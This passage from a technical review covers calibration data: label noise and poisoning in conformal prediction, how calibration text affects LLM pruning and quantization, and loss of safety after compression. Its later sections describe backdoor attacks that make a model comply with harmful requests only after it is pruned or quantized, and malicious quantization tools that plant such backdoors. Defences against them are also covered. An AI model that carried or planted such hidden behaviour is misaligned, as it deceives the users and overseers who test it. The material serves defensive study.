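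The engineer can measure everything here except the true coverage, and can calculate that from the rest. In the example, if the sets average two diagnoses and contain 76% of the recorded labels, the true coverage is (0.76 − 0.04)/0.8 = 90%. The right threshold is therefore the one whose sets contain 76% of the recorded labels.

Measurements from a finite calibration set are uncertain, so methods of this kind add a safety margin. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) found that the margins in earlier methods were too large to be useful when there were many possible answers, and derived a smaller one. In its experiments, the methods reached the required coverage without any margin, so the margin required by the theory is still larger than these cases needed. The paper assumes that label errors depend only on the true answer. It leaves open the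 case where they also depend on the image, as they would if radiologists made more errors on blurred scans.

Clarkson and colleagues tested their correction on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs whose labels contain real human mistakes. Standard conformal prediction covered the true answer considerably more often than the target rate, and the correction reduced both the excess coverage and the size of the prediction sets.

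Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025) studied numerical predictions in *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, using the task of predicting patients' ages from chest X-rays. They added random errors to the ages in the calibration set, with a standard deviation one-fifth that of the ages themselves. Their method assumes the spread of these errors is known, estimates what the coverage would be without them, and lowers the threshold until that estimate reaches 90%. Interval lengths in the table are in standard deviations of age.

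| Calibration ages | Coverage | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.0% | 0.58 |
| With errors, no correction | 96.1% | 0.95 |
| With errors, corrected at the right noise level | 90.6% | 0.67 |
| With errors, noise level understated by a quarter | 91.5% | 0.71 |
| With errors, noise level overstated by a quarter | 88.5% | 0.60 |

Ignoring the errors made the intervals 64% longer. If the noise is overestimated, 90% coverage is no longer guaranteed, while underestimating it only makes the intervals longer than necessary, so a low guess is safer. Cohen and colleagues also estimated the noise from a model trained on ages with the same kind of errors, using the cases where the model's predicted uncertainty was lowest. They got 0.205 when the true value was 0.2 and 0.314 when it was 0.3, and coverage stayed between 90% and 91%. The estimate relies on some cases being so easy that almost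 all the uncertainty comes from the labels.

Privacy schemes are an exception because the engineer knows the error rate. In one version, patients or hospitals randomly replace some of their labels before sending them, at a rate fixed in advance, so that the recipient can't be sure of any single diagnosis. If everyone follows the rules, the correction uses the exact rate.

In online conformal prediction, the system adjusts the threshold after each case instead of fixing it in advance, raising it after a miss and lowering it slightly after a success. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that random label errors push the miss rate away from its target, and more errors push it further. A modified update rule brings the miss rate back to its target, but again only if the engineer knows the error rate and every wrong label is equally likely. *Online Conformal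 Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) criticises an earlier correction for these two limitations and aims to handle more general corruption. It also warns that results from the wider theory of online learning do not carry over directly, because they usually limit a system's total loss, and a low total loss does not ensure the right number of misses.

None of these corrections is safe against the intruder who replaces the 50 highest scores. Suppose the hospital learns that 5% of its labels are wrong, assumes the errors are random, and applies the formula for ten possible diagnoses and prediction sets that contain one diagnosis on average. It would then aim to cover 86% of the recorded labels, which would lower the threshold again, from the 851st original score to about the 811th, and reduce coverage from 85% to 81%.

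### Attacks through the model or through partners

An attacker may find it easier to reach the training data than the calibration file. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied attackers who add slightly altered, correctly labelled images to the training set but cannot see the model or change the images it receives in use. With 2% of the training data altered on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the prediction sets for the targeted images shrank by nearly half, from an average of two answers to about one. The model's answers and overall coverage mostly stayed the same. Three existing defences against poisoning weakened the effect, but the sets still shrank by 34% to 39%. A doctor who uses the size of the set to decide which patients need a second look would pass over the targeted ones.

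Overall coverage stayed normal because the engineer sets the threshold after training. A damaged model scores cases differently, but it does so for calibration cases and new cases alike, so the ranking argument still works. Clean calibration data therefore protect average coverage even when the training data are poisoned. They do not protect a patient the attacker has targeted, and they may not protect average coverage either if the attacker knows the calibration cases and can train the model to behave differently on them.

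When hospitals pool their calibration scores without sharing records, a dishonest partner can change the threshold directly. In *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on how far malicious participants can move coverage under their method, and showed that coverage approaches the target as the data grows. They also provided a way to estimate the number of malicious participants when it is unknown, and tested the method on five datasets, including real healthcare data.

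### Voting among several thresholds

Average coverage can hold even when an attacker has changed the prediction set for an individual patient. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, therefore ask whether a limited number of bad records could change the set for one case. Their attacker can add records, delete records and change labels. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* did not allow for additions or deletions.

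The method splits the calibration set into *k* parts. It assigns each image to a part using a fixed calculation on the image's contents, such as the sum of its pixel values, so adding or deleting one image affects only one part. The engineer uses each part to set a separate threshold. A new case then gets *k* prediction sets, and the final set keeps only the answers that appear in a large enough majority of them.

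The size of the majority required depends on α. The main experiment used 22 parts and a 90% target. If each of the 22 sets has a 90% chance of containing the true answer, and the sets are treated as independent, the chance that 17 or fewer contain it is about 6%, and the chance that 18 or fewer do is about 17%. Requiring 19 sets would therefore exclude the true answer more often than the permitted 10%, so the final set includes any answer that at least 18 of the 22 sets contain.

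The certificate, a mathematical guarantee for one prediction set, follows from counting votes. An attacker who adds, deletes or relabels *r* records can change at most *r* of the 22 sets. (Altering an image counts as two changes, because the new version may belong to a different part.) If *m* sets contain an answer, then

- the attacker cannot remove an included answer if *m* − *r* ≥ 18;
- the attacker cannot add an excluded answer if *m* + *r* ≤ 17.

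Scholten and Günnemann tested this with 1,000 calibration images and 9,000 test images from CIFAR-10. Coverage was 90.2%. Over 93% of the prediction sets could not lose an answer if an attacker altered four calibration records, and over 87% could not gain one if an attacker altered 15. The difference between four and 15 comes from the 18-vote rule. An answer with all 22 votes stays in the set after losing four votes but not five, while an answer with no votes would need to gain 18 to get in.

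The 93% needs careful reading because it includes empty sets. An empty set cannot lose an answer, so the paper's definition counts it as reliable in this respect. The sets contained 0.94 answers on average, which means at least 6% of them were empty.

A few bad records can move a single threshold only slightly. In the hospital's file of 1,000, adding, deleting or relabelling four records could move the threshold no further than the 897th or 905th original score. The true answer's score falls between those two scores for fewer than 1% of new patients. The vote may therefore add little to the protection that ordinary conformal prediction provides against four bad calibration records.

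The theorem compares a clean file with any tampered version of it, but the calculation also works when an engineer starts with the tampered version. If no change of up to *r* records could add an answer to the set computed from that file, then undoing the tampering could not add one either, so the attacker has not removed any answer that the clean file would have produced.

Splitting the data also requires enough of it. If a part has too few cases, the rank in the threshold formula is higher than the number of scores, and the set has to include every answer. With equal parts, the minimum is

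$$n \ge k\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)$$

At 90% coverage each part needs at least nine cases, so 22 parts need at least 198. At 99% each part needs 99, so 22 parts need 2,178. The certificate requires *r* more cases in the smallest part, so that an attacker cannot push that part below the minimum by deleting records. The hospital with 500 X-rays and a 99% target could make at most five parts. Even with exactly 100 X-rays in each part, it could keep a prediction set from losing an answer only if the attacker altered a single record.

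The guarantees are much weaker when the attacker can also reach the training data, because poisoned training data changes the scores of new cases as well as the thresholds. Scholten and Günnemann handle this by training 100 separate classifiers on different parts of the training data and basing the score on how many of them vote for each answer. With four poisoned training records and a clean calibration set, just over 34% of the prediction sets could not lose an answer. With three poisoned records in each dataset and the calibration data split into 40 parts, just over 31% could not. The sets were also larger, and so less useful, averaging 3.18 and 3.41 of the ten possible answers, compared with 0.94 when the method protected only the calibration data. Each classifier learns from a hundredth of the images, which lowers its accuracy, and this is a larger problem on datasets with more classes.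 Zhang and colleagues mention EnCP, a 2026 method that also divides the data and takes a vote, and that covers poisoning of either the training or the calibration set.

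## Data used to compress language models

The text that guides compression has no labels to get wrong, but it determines which parts of a model's behaviour the compression method tries to keep. If the text contains only English news, it gives the method no information about how well the smaller model will write code or answer in Japanese.

### From text to weights

A language model consists of layers, and each layer contains several grids of weights, or matrices. When the model processes a passage, it multiplies each matrix by a column of numbers for every token, called activations, and passes the results on. If *W* is a matrix of weights and *X* holds its input activations for all the calibration text, the output is *WX*.

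To compress the model, an engineer runs the text through it, records *X* at each layer, and has a program look for cheaper weights $\hat{W}$ that give nearly the same output:

$$\min_{\hat{W}} \; \lVert WX - \hat{W}X \rVert_2^2$$

The double bars and the exponent mean that the program squares every difference and adds up the squares. A constraint sets how small the model must become, for instance by requiring half of the weights to be zero or each weight to fit into four bits. The text provides the inputs on which the program compares the two sets of weights. It contains no correct answers, because the original model supplies the target.

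Searching every possible $\hat{W}$ would take far too long, so practical methods use shortcuts. The simplest way to prune is to remove the weights closest to zero, which requires no text. Wanda, a popular pruning method, also considers how large a weight's input usually is. It gives each weight the score

$$|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares of input *j* over all the calibration tokens. Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring weights in each row of the matrix.

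Suppose a row has only two weights, 0.5 and 0.8, and Wanda removes one of them. The first weight's input is large in news articles, and the second weight's input is large in computer code.

| Calibration text | Size of input 1 | Size of input 2 | Score of the 0.5 weight | Score of the 0.8 weight | Weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 10 | 3 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Code | 3 | 10 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 0.5 |

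Removing a weight increases the error in the formula above by the square of the weight's score, if nothing else changes. After calibration on news, the model loses the 0.8 weight, which adds 2.4² = 5.76 to the error on news. On code, removing the same weight adds 8² = 64, whereas removing the other weight would have added only 2.25.

SparseGPT, another pruning method, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes. This requires measuring how the inputs vary together, as well as how large they are. According to *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025), SparseGPT's score is approximately the square of Wanda's if the inputs are treated as unrelated.

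GPTQ applies a similar correction to quantization. It rounds some of the weights, then changes the others to cancel the error before rounding them too. For example, if two weights are both 0.4 and must become whole numbers, simple rounding turns both into 0. If their two inputs are always equal in the calibration text, GPTQ can round the first weight to 0, add the missing 0.4 to the second, and round the resulting 0.8 to 1. When both inputs are 1, the original output is 0.8, GPTQ's is 1 and simple rounding's is 0. But the correction can be worse than none if later inputs don't follow the same pattern. When the inputs are 1 and −1, the original weights and simple rounding both give 0, while GPTQ's weights give −1.

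AWQ, the other quantization method that most of these studies use, relies less on such relationships. It uses the activations to find the small share of weights that matter most and rescales those weights before rounding so that they lose less precision.

Round-to-nearest, the simple rounding in the example, needs no calibration text. NF4, a 4-bit format with fixed levels, doesn't need any either. QLoRA, a well-known method that uses NF4, does fine-tune the model on data after quantizing it. Methods that also store activations at low precision often use calibration text to choose the range of activation values to represent. If a later input produces a value outside that range, the model replaces it with the nearest limit.

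### How much the choice of text matters

Early papers on these methods generally treated the exact choice of text as unimportant. Williams and Aletras tested that assumption in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*. They drew ten random samples from each of five collections of English text and used each of the 50 samples to compress nine models with four methods, which produced 1,800 compressed models. They tested each compressed model on ten tasks and measured how well it predicted text from Wikipedia.

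The largest differences came from different samples of the same collection, C4. When LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, was pruned with SparseGPT using each of ten samples, its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another ranged from 52.7% to 61.7%. Guessing gives about 50%. That test has far fewer questions than the others, so chance probably exaggerates the range, but accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions still ranged from 66.4% to 73.0%.

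Nobody had altered these samples. Someone who wanted to damage the model could draw ten samples, keep the worst and publish a file in which every passage was genuine. A company could also keep the sample that scored best on a well-known benchmark. Williams and Aletras therefore recommend publishing the calibration text itself. Many researchers publish only the code that draws the sample, and that code may draw a different sample under another version of the software.

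The differences were smaller when averaged over the ten tasks. The gap between the best and worst of the 50 samples was 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points for the two quantization methods, GPTQ and SpQR, depending on the model. It was 2.4 to 4.8 points for SparseGPT. The compression method mattered more than the calibration text. LLaMA-7B averaged 64.3% before compression, about 63% after GPTQ and between 52% and 54% after SparseGPT. GPTQ also saved more memory, because it cut each weight from 16 bits to 4 while SparseGPT removed half the weights.

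These differences may not show up in perplexity, the usual measure of a compressed model's quality. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Across ten samples of news used to calibrate SparseGPT, the compressed models' perplexity averaged 12.72 with a standard deviation of only 0.18, but their accuracy on the yes-or-no questions ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%. For LLaMA-7B, calibrating SparseGPT on Wikipedia even gave the best perplexity of the five collections but the worst average accuracy. The perplexity test also used Wikipedia articles, which gave Wikipedia calibration an advantage.

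As an extreme test, *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2024) replaced the calibration text with tokens picked at random from the model's vocabulary. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 67.8% before compression.

| Method | C4 | Random tokens | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ (quantization) | 66.9% | 66.0% | 0.9 |
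| Wanda (pruning) | 49.0% | 44.7% | 4.3 |
| SparseGPT (pruning) | 54.8% | 47.3% | 7.5 |

AWQ barely needed meaningful text to do well on these tasks. SparseGPT depended most on real text, as one would expect of a method that takes more information from it, but even with random tokens it did better than Wanda. Losses were larger with pruning, probably because a removed weight contributes nothing, while a rounded one is still close to its old value.

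### Subject, language and worked reasoning

The tasks in those two studies mostly test common sense and reading. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, added mathematics and programming and found that the text matters more there, even for quantization. These are their results, in percent, for LLaMA3-8B:

| Calibration text | Maths, GPTQ | Code, GPTQ | Maths, SparseGPT | Code, SparseGPT |
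|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 31.2 | 34.8 | 19.2 | 15.3 |
| Maths questions | 36.9 | 32.2 | 23.6 | 14.2 |
| Questions about code | 29.8 | 39.3 | 16.8 | 19.3 |

Calibrating on text that matched the test's subject added about four to six points under both methods. The pruned model gained proportionally more because its score was so low after pruning. Each specialised text made the model slightly worse at the other subject, and the maths questions also lowered the GPTQ version's common-sense score by two points. This is a good trade for a company that wants a model for a single purpose, but someone who downloads a compressed model without knowing its calibration text can't tell which abilities its maker favoured at the expense of others.

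Language had the largest effect. With GPTQ, LLaMA3-8B scored 31.2% on maths after calibration on English text and 16.7% after calibration on Japanese. On code, it scored 34.8% with English and 13.3% with the worst language. The model had learned mostly from English, and He and colleagues think that text in other languages activates different parts of it. Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model, was much less affected. When Chinese text replaced English, its code score fell by 3.8% in relative terms, compared with 54.3% for LLaMA3-8B.

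In a test covering several languages, calibration text in a given language gave better results for that language than English text did. C4 and the commonly used Wikipedia collections are in English, as were all the texts, models and tasks that Williams and Aletras used. A team that serves Japanese customers could therefore follow the usual practice and lose quality in Japanese without seeing the loss on its English benchmarks. Calibration data should include every language the model will serve, in proportion to its importance, according to He and colleagues.

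The form of the calibration text matters too. Qwen2.5-7B, compressed with AWQ, scored 51.8% on maths when He and colleagues calibrated on common-sense questions with answers and worked reasoning, and 47.3% when they calibrated on ordinary text. The questions were not about maths, so the reasoning steps probably helped to preserve something the model uses for both kinds of problem.

### Methods that hardly react to the text

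Several quantization papers from 2026 report that their methods are insensitive to the choice of calibration data. Wee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference*, found that perplexity changed by at most 0.065 when they varied the number of calibration passages between 128 and 512, and by 0.06 to 0.10 when they replaced Wikipedia with C4. They attribute this to a grid of rounding levels that does not depend on the data. *SpectrumQuant* (2026) reports broadly consistent results across Wikipedia, newspaper and web text. The older method AWQ also looks stable when the number of passages changes. In *Enhancing Post-Training Quantization via Future Activation Awareness* (2026), its perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed between 8.01 and 8.21 for samples of 16 to 128 passages.

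Two other papers reach the same conclusion, but their own results include exceptions. *TWLA* (2026), which reduces weights to three possible values, describes its method as highly robust to the choice of data, yet calibrating on the newspaper collection gave clearly lower accuracy than calibrating on Wikipedia or C4 for every model tested. In *LoopQuant* (2026), task accuracy stayed fairly stable, but calibrating on C4 cut one model's perplexity on C4 from 14.00 to 11.86.

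Much of this evidence is perplexity scores, which did not reflect large differences that Williams and Aletras found. The evidence on AWQ also calls for caution. He and colleagues describe it as consistent across all abilities even with 16 passages, but in their own figures LLaMA3-8B's code score under AWQ was 46.4% with 16 passages and 38.7% with 128. More text should not lower a score by nearly eight points, so an unlucky sample may be part of the explanation. An engineer who needs a model for programming would have to test it on programming, preferably after compressing it with several samples.

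### Choosing the text, or letting the model write it

He and colleagues also propose a way to choose calibration text. To cover the range of the model's internal behaviour with few passages, they run many candidates through the original model, group those that produce similar activations, and take the most typical passage from each group. The chosen passages consistently beat random samples, but by at most about two and a half points and usually less. Under AWQ, LLaMA3-8B scored 37.9% on maths with the chosen passages, 37.2% with random passages from C4, and 41.9% with maths questions, so matching the text to the model's future task helped more than careful selection for general use. In *NIRVANA*, Ai, Wei and colleagues (2025) select calibration data for a different kind of pruning, which removes whole units of the network. They look for the subset that changes the model's outputs least.

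Another solution is to have the model generate its own calibration text. Williams and colleagues had each model produce 128 passages without a prompt. They expected this text to resemble the model's training data, which most developers keep secret. It matched or beat the other artificial texts in 17 of 20 cases and often did as well as real text. Under SparseGPT, Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.8% with its own text and 54.8% with C4. Under GPTQ, Gemma 2B, a small Google model, scored 59.9% with its own text and 58.7% with C4. Three of the models were multilingual, so the researchers began each passage with a common English word to keep the comparison fair.

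Having the model write its own calibration text avoids the risk that someone has altered an outside file. It does not help if someone has tampered with the model itself, because the tampered model then writes the text.

### Safety after compression

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and compression can weaken this even with ordinary text. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, stored both the weights and the activations of several models in four bits, calibrating on 128 passages from Wikipedia. On SafetyBench, a test of knowledge and judgement about safety, LLaMA3.1-8B fell from 62.6% to 57.5% under the best existing method. Its accuracy on general tasks fell less, from 68.0% to 65.3%. (Round-to-nearest and GPTQ without any preparatory step scored about 37%, but at this precision those models had broken down generally.)

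Wee, Kim and colleagues blame the objective rather than the text. A method that minimises the difference in outputs treats all differences alike, though only a few may matter for safety. Their remedy also uses the model from before safety training. It makes the compressed model's outputs more like the finished version's and less like the earlier one's on the words where the two disagree most. With the same Wikipedia passages, this raised LLaMA3.1-8B's score to 60.1%. The gains on LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B were under one point.

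Harmful examples in the data can do far more damage. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat to four bits with three methods, using ten examples each time. Each set contained ordinary requests and answers, harmful requests with harmful answers, or "indirectly harmful" examples, which have no toxic content but train the model to obey. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests after quantization, compared with 0.3% before.

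| Method | Ten ordinary examples | Ten indirectly harmful examples | Ten harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

The paper's text gives different figures for some of these cases, including 83.7% instead of 71.2% for LLM-QAT with harmful examples, but either figure is a collapse. Using eight bits instead of four hardly helped, as AQLM with ten harmful examples still produced 75.3%. The model's general usefulness fell only slightly, so an ordinary quality test would not have revealed the change.

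All three methods fine-tune the model on the examples, so it learns to give the answers in the file. GPTQ and Wanda only measure activations, so these results do not show that harmful text would have the same effect in them. Chen and colleagues tested one method without fine-tuning, AWQ, and found 42.4% compliance. This can't be compared with the 0.3%, because they measured it while deliberately varying the settings that control how the model picks its words, and under such settings even the original model complied with up to 29.8% of the requests. They list AWQ as using no dataset, which is true of fine-tuning data, but AWQ normally measures activations on sample text.

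The formula for layer-by-layer compression suggests that harmful text has a different effect in this process. The program is designed to reproduce what the original model does with the text, and a well-trained model refuses harmful requests, so including such requests might even help preserve the refusals. By the same reasoning, an attacker who controls only the text would find it easier to remove an ability from the model, by leaving out the relevant passages, than to teach it something new.

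### When the model or the software is compromised

Clean calibration text cannot rule out sabotage, because an attacker can prepare the model or alter the software instead.

Egashira and colleagues studied an attacker who publishes a model that behaves well until someone prunes it. The attacker hides the bad behaviour in weights that pruning usually keeps and masks it with weights that pruning usually removes. The victim tests the downloaded model, finds nothing wrong, and then triggers the bad behaviour by pruning the model. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 9.3% of harmful requests before pruning and 93.0% after the pruning method Wanda removed half of its weights. The same pruning raised the rate for an untampered copy from 7.7% to 22.0%. Other versions of the attack made models refuse harmless questions or insert a brand name into their answers.

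The attacker needs full control of the model before it is published but does not need to know the victim's calibration text. Egashira and colleagues prepared their models with C4 and pruned them with Wikipedia text, and the attack still worked. Different texts change some scores, as in the two-weight example, but mostly the same weights get the very lowest scores. Similar attacks exist for quantization.

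An attacker who controls the quantization software can plant a backdoor in the finished model. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, QuRA, in which malicious code inside a quantization tool influences whether weights round up or down. The user supplies a clean model and clean calibration data, and the code makes its own altered copies of the data while it runs. The attack succeeded nearly every time in most experiments and barely changed accuracy on ordinary inputs. Inspecting the user's calibration file would not reveal the attack, because the file on disk never changes.

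QuRA's experiments used fairly small models. *LLMQuA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same team, extends the idea to large language models. Its attack made models refuse more than 90% of the targeted questions. It also reduced the accuracy of content-screening models by up to 67.9% on cases they had previously judged correctly. Many existing defences failed to detect the attack reliably or required much more computing. Signed software would help against someone who alters a tool after its release, but not against a dishonest developer.

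### Defences and repairs

Calibration text can sometimes work as a defence. Egashira and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia text with 512 harmful requests followed by refusals, then pruned half the weights in their tampered models. The table shows how often the pruned models complied with harmful requests.

| Model | SparseGPT, Wikipedia | SparseGPT, refusals | Wanda, Wikipedia | Wanda, refusals |
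|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.0% | 0.1% | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 89.3% | 1.0% | 80.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.7% | 3.7% | 93.0% | 90.3% |

SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to reproduce the behaviour of the unpruned model, which refused harmful requests. Wanda only chooses which weights to remove, so it cannot restore a refusal that depended on them. The result also shows that calibration text can greatly change a model's safety without fine-tuning, at least in a tampered model and towards greater safety. However, the model lost an average of 3.6 points on general benchmarks under SparseGPT. The user would also have to guess what the attacker had planted, because calibrating on refusals of harmful requests would not obviously remove a hidden brand name.

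Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on general examples alone after pruning also did not stop it from complying with harmful requests. When half of the examples were refusals of such requests, compliance fell almost to zero after five training steps.

Q-resafe is a repair method for quantized models. Chen and colleagues give the same prompts to the original and the quantized model, mark the original's answers as preferred, and train the quantized model on these pairs, changing only the weights that seem most important for safety. On ordinary data, this reduced the 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance to 1.8%. With 100 harmful examples in the data, the repaired model complied 13.6 points more often than the original, compared with up to 92.3 points for methods without the repair. Ordinary preference tuning on the same pairs was about as effective but took roughly three to eight times as much computing.

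In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) use only harmless calibration text to repair models that someone has prepared to misbehave after quantization. They send the same activations through the original and quantized versions of each matrix and record how the outputs differ. A small added component then restores the original output where the differences are largest. On Qwen2.5-3B, the repair reduced compliance rates after three attacks from between 82% and 88% to between 0% and 4%. It also recovered most of the general knowledge lost in quantization. A lighter version, which adds about 3.2% to the model's memory use, reduced the rates to between 0% and 5.3%.

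Some earlier defences did equally well on that model. Adding random noise to the weights reduced the three attacks to under 4%, but noise a tenth as strong left one of them at 33%. An engineer who does not know about the attack cannot find the right strength. QuantGuard, which changes how weights round, worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but left one attack on Google's Gemma-2-2B at 63%, where ReQOR reduced it to zero.

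ReQOR copies the original model's outputs, so it would preserve a backdoor that was already active before quantization, such as one planted by poisoning during fine-tuning. Seo and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not control how the user quantizes the model, so their results do not show whether the repair would work against compromised software such as QuRA.

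## Labelling errors and unrepresentative samples

Many labels in calibration and tuning data are wrong even though nobody has tampered with them. A sample can also contain too few of the cases that are difficult for the model.

### Error rates in well-known datasets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets. A program flagged labels that conflicted with a model's predictions, and five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them for the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five confirmed it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 5.8% for ImageNet (photographs) and 10.1% for QuickDraw (quick sketches). The true rates may be higher, because nobody checked the labels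 that the program did not flag.

Recent audits of tuning data have found far more errors, partly because the tasks are harder to label. In SWE-Gym, for example, a collection of programming tasks, a model reads a bug report and writes a fix. The model earns a reward if the fix passes hidden tests, so the tests act as labels. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two AI models look for tests that reject correct fixes. They counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the report. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had such a test. Some tests required an exact message or a function name that was not in the report. Other tests accepted wrong fixes, and about a quarter of the passing fixes broke something that had worked before.

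When a model never solves a task, the cause may be a faulty test rather than the task's difficulty. In a sample of the original collection, 74% of the tasks the model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Dropping the unsolved tasks did not help, because the model learns almost nothing from a task it always fails. However, training on audited tasks of the same number and difficulty raised success rates on two other benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points.

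Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found faults in 372 of 600 training examples (62%) from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with the database queries that answer them. Models trained on the original sample were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the version Zhu and Kang corrected. But error rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. According to *SALUS* (2026), one study found errors in 6.9% of BIRD's development set and another in 50.1%.

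Researchers can also misjudge which labels are wrong. An earlier study reported that a model learned mathematics nearly as well from only incorrect answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly incorrect answers and found that at least 16% were right. When they removed these, a model trained on the rest did 8% to 10% worse than one trained on clean data.

Preference datasets also contain more basic errors. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) found that HH-RLHF, a public collection of about 160,000 preference pairs from the AI company Anthropic, includes pairs with an empty response and pairs whose chosen and rejected responses are identical. In UltraFeedback, another popular dataset, a scoring bug went unnoticed for months. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026).

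Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, had an AI model judge randomly chosen HH-RLHF training records, and it found fault with 14.9%. That figure depends on which model does the judging. In the test part of the dataset, the same model identified 191 errors, but two other companies' models both agreed on only 38 of them. Correcting the faults found in the training part raised a tuned model's accuracy from 68.45% to 68.96%. The corrections covered only about 2% of the records, so this gain is weak evidence of how much all the errors together reduce accuracy.

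### Mistakes and real disagreement

Some disputed labels are not mistakes. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that Northcutt and colleagues counted as wrong, the crowdworkers agreed on a replacement for 1,428. For another 597, most workers thought that both the original label and the suggested alternative applied. For film reviews labelled positive or negative, they reached no majority on 552 of the 725 supposed errors, probably because many of those reviews are mixed.

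Researchers often measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two radiologists each mark 20 of 100 scans as pneumonia and agree on 80 scans overall. If they had marked scans at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Despite the 80% overall agreement, the radiologists agree on only ten cases of pneumonia, and each has marked ten that the other rejects.

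Preference judgements often produce low agreement scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of responses. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Raters clearly disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

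Most of this disagreement came from taste or unclear requests. If one person wants a short answer about necklaces and another wants a long one, neither has made a mistake. In a sample of disputed pairs, differences over length played a part in 38% of MultiPref cases and 44% of HelpSteer2 cases. Factual errors and other defects in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

Raters may not hold strong views on these choices. Wu asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and explain why, but sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as though it were their choice. Participants didn't report the switch in 91% of cases, and some praised the response they had rejected. Some may have noticed without saying so, since 40% showed some awareness of the switches. The experiment still suggests that many preference labels record weak choices that the same person might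 reverse on another day.

### How an average hides a group

Suppose children make up 10% of the hospital's patients, and the program's prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for only 60% of them. If coverage is 93.3% for everyone else, overall coverage is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 93.3% ≈ 90%. The hospital meets its 90% target even though the sets omit the true diagnosis for 40% of children.

The obvious check is to measure coverage for children separately, but a small group gives an unreliable measurement. The standard error of a measured rate *p* is

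$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which for a rate of 90% is 0.95 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 5.5 points with 30. If the hospital tested 30 children and measured 80%, the result would be less than two standard errors below the target, so it could be bad luck.

Such gaps occur in real data, though they are often smaller than in the example. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) set one threshold for 12 groups defined by race and education. With a 90% target, coverage ranged from 86.7% for Black college graduates to 92.3% for a group of Asian and other respondents with some college education. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) found that a single calibration for brain volume forecasts gave intervals that were too narrow for Black and Asian participants and for people with two copies of a gene variant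 linked to Alzheimer's disease.

### Calibrating each group separately

Group-wise calibration sets a separate threshold for each group, using only that group's calibration cases. The conformal guarantee then holds within each group, provided the group's new cases resemble its calibration cases. Researchers call this Mondrian conformal prediction when the groups do not overlap. A child scanned on the older scanner belongs to two overlapping groups, and *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a more general method for such cases.

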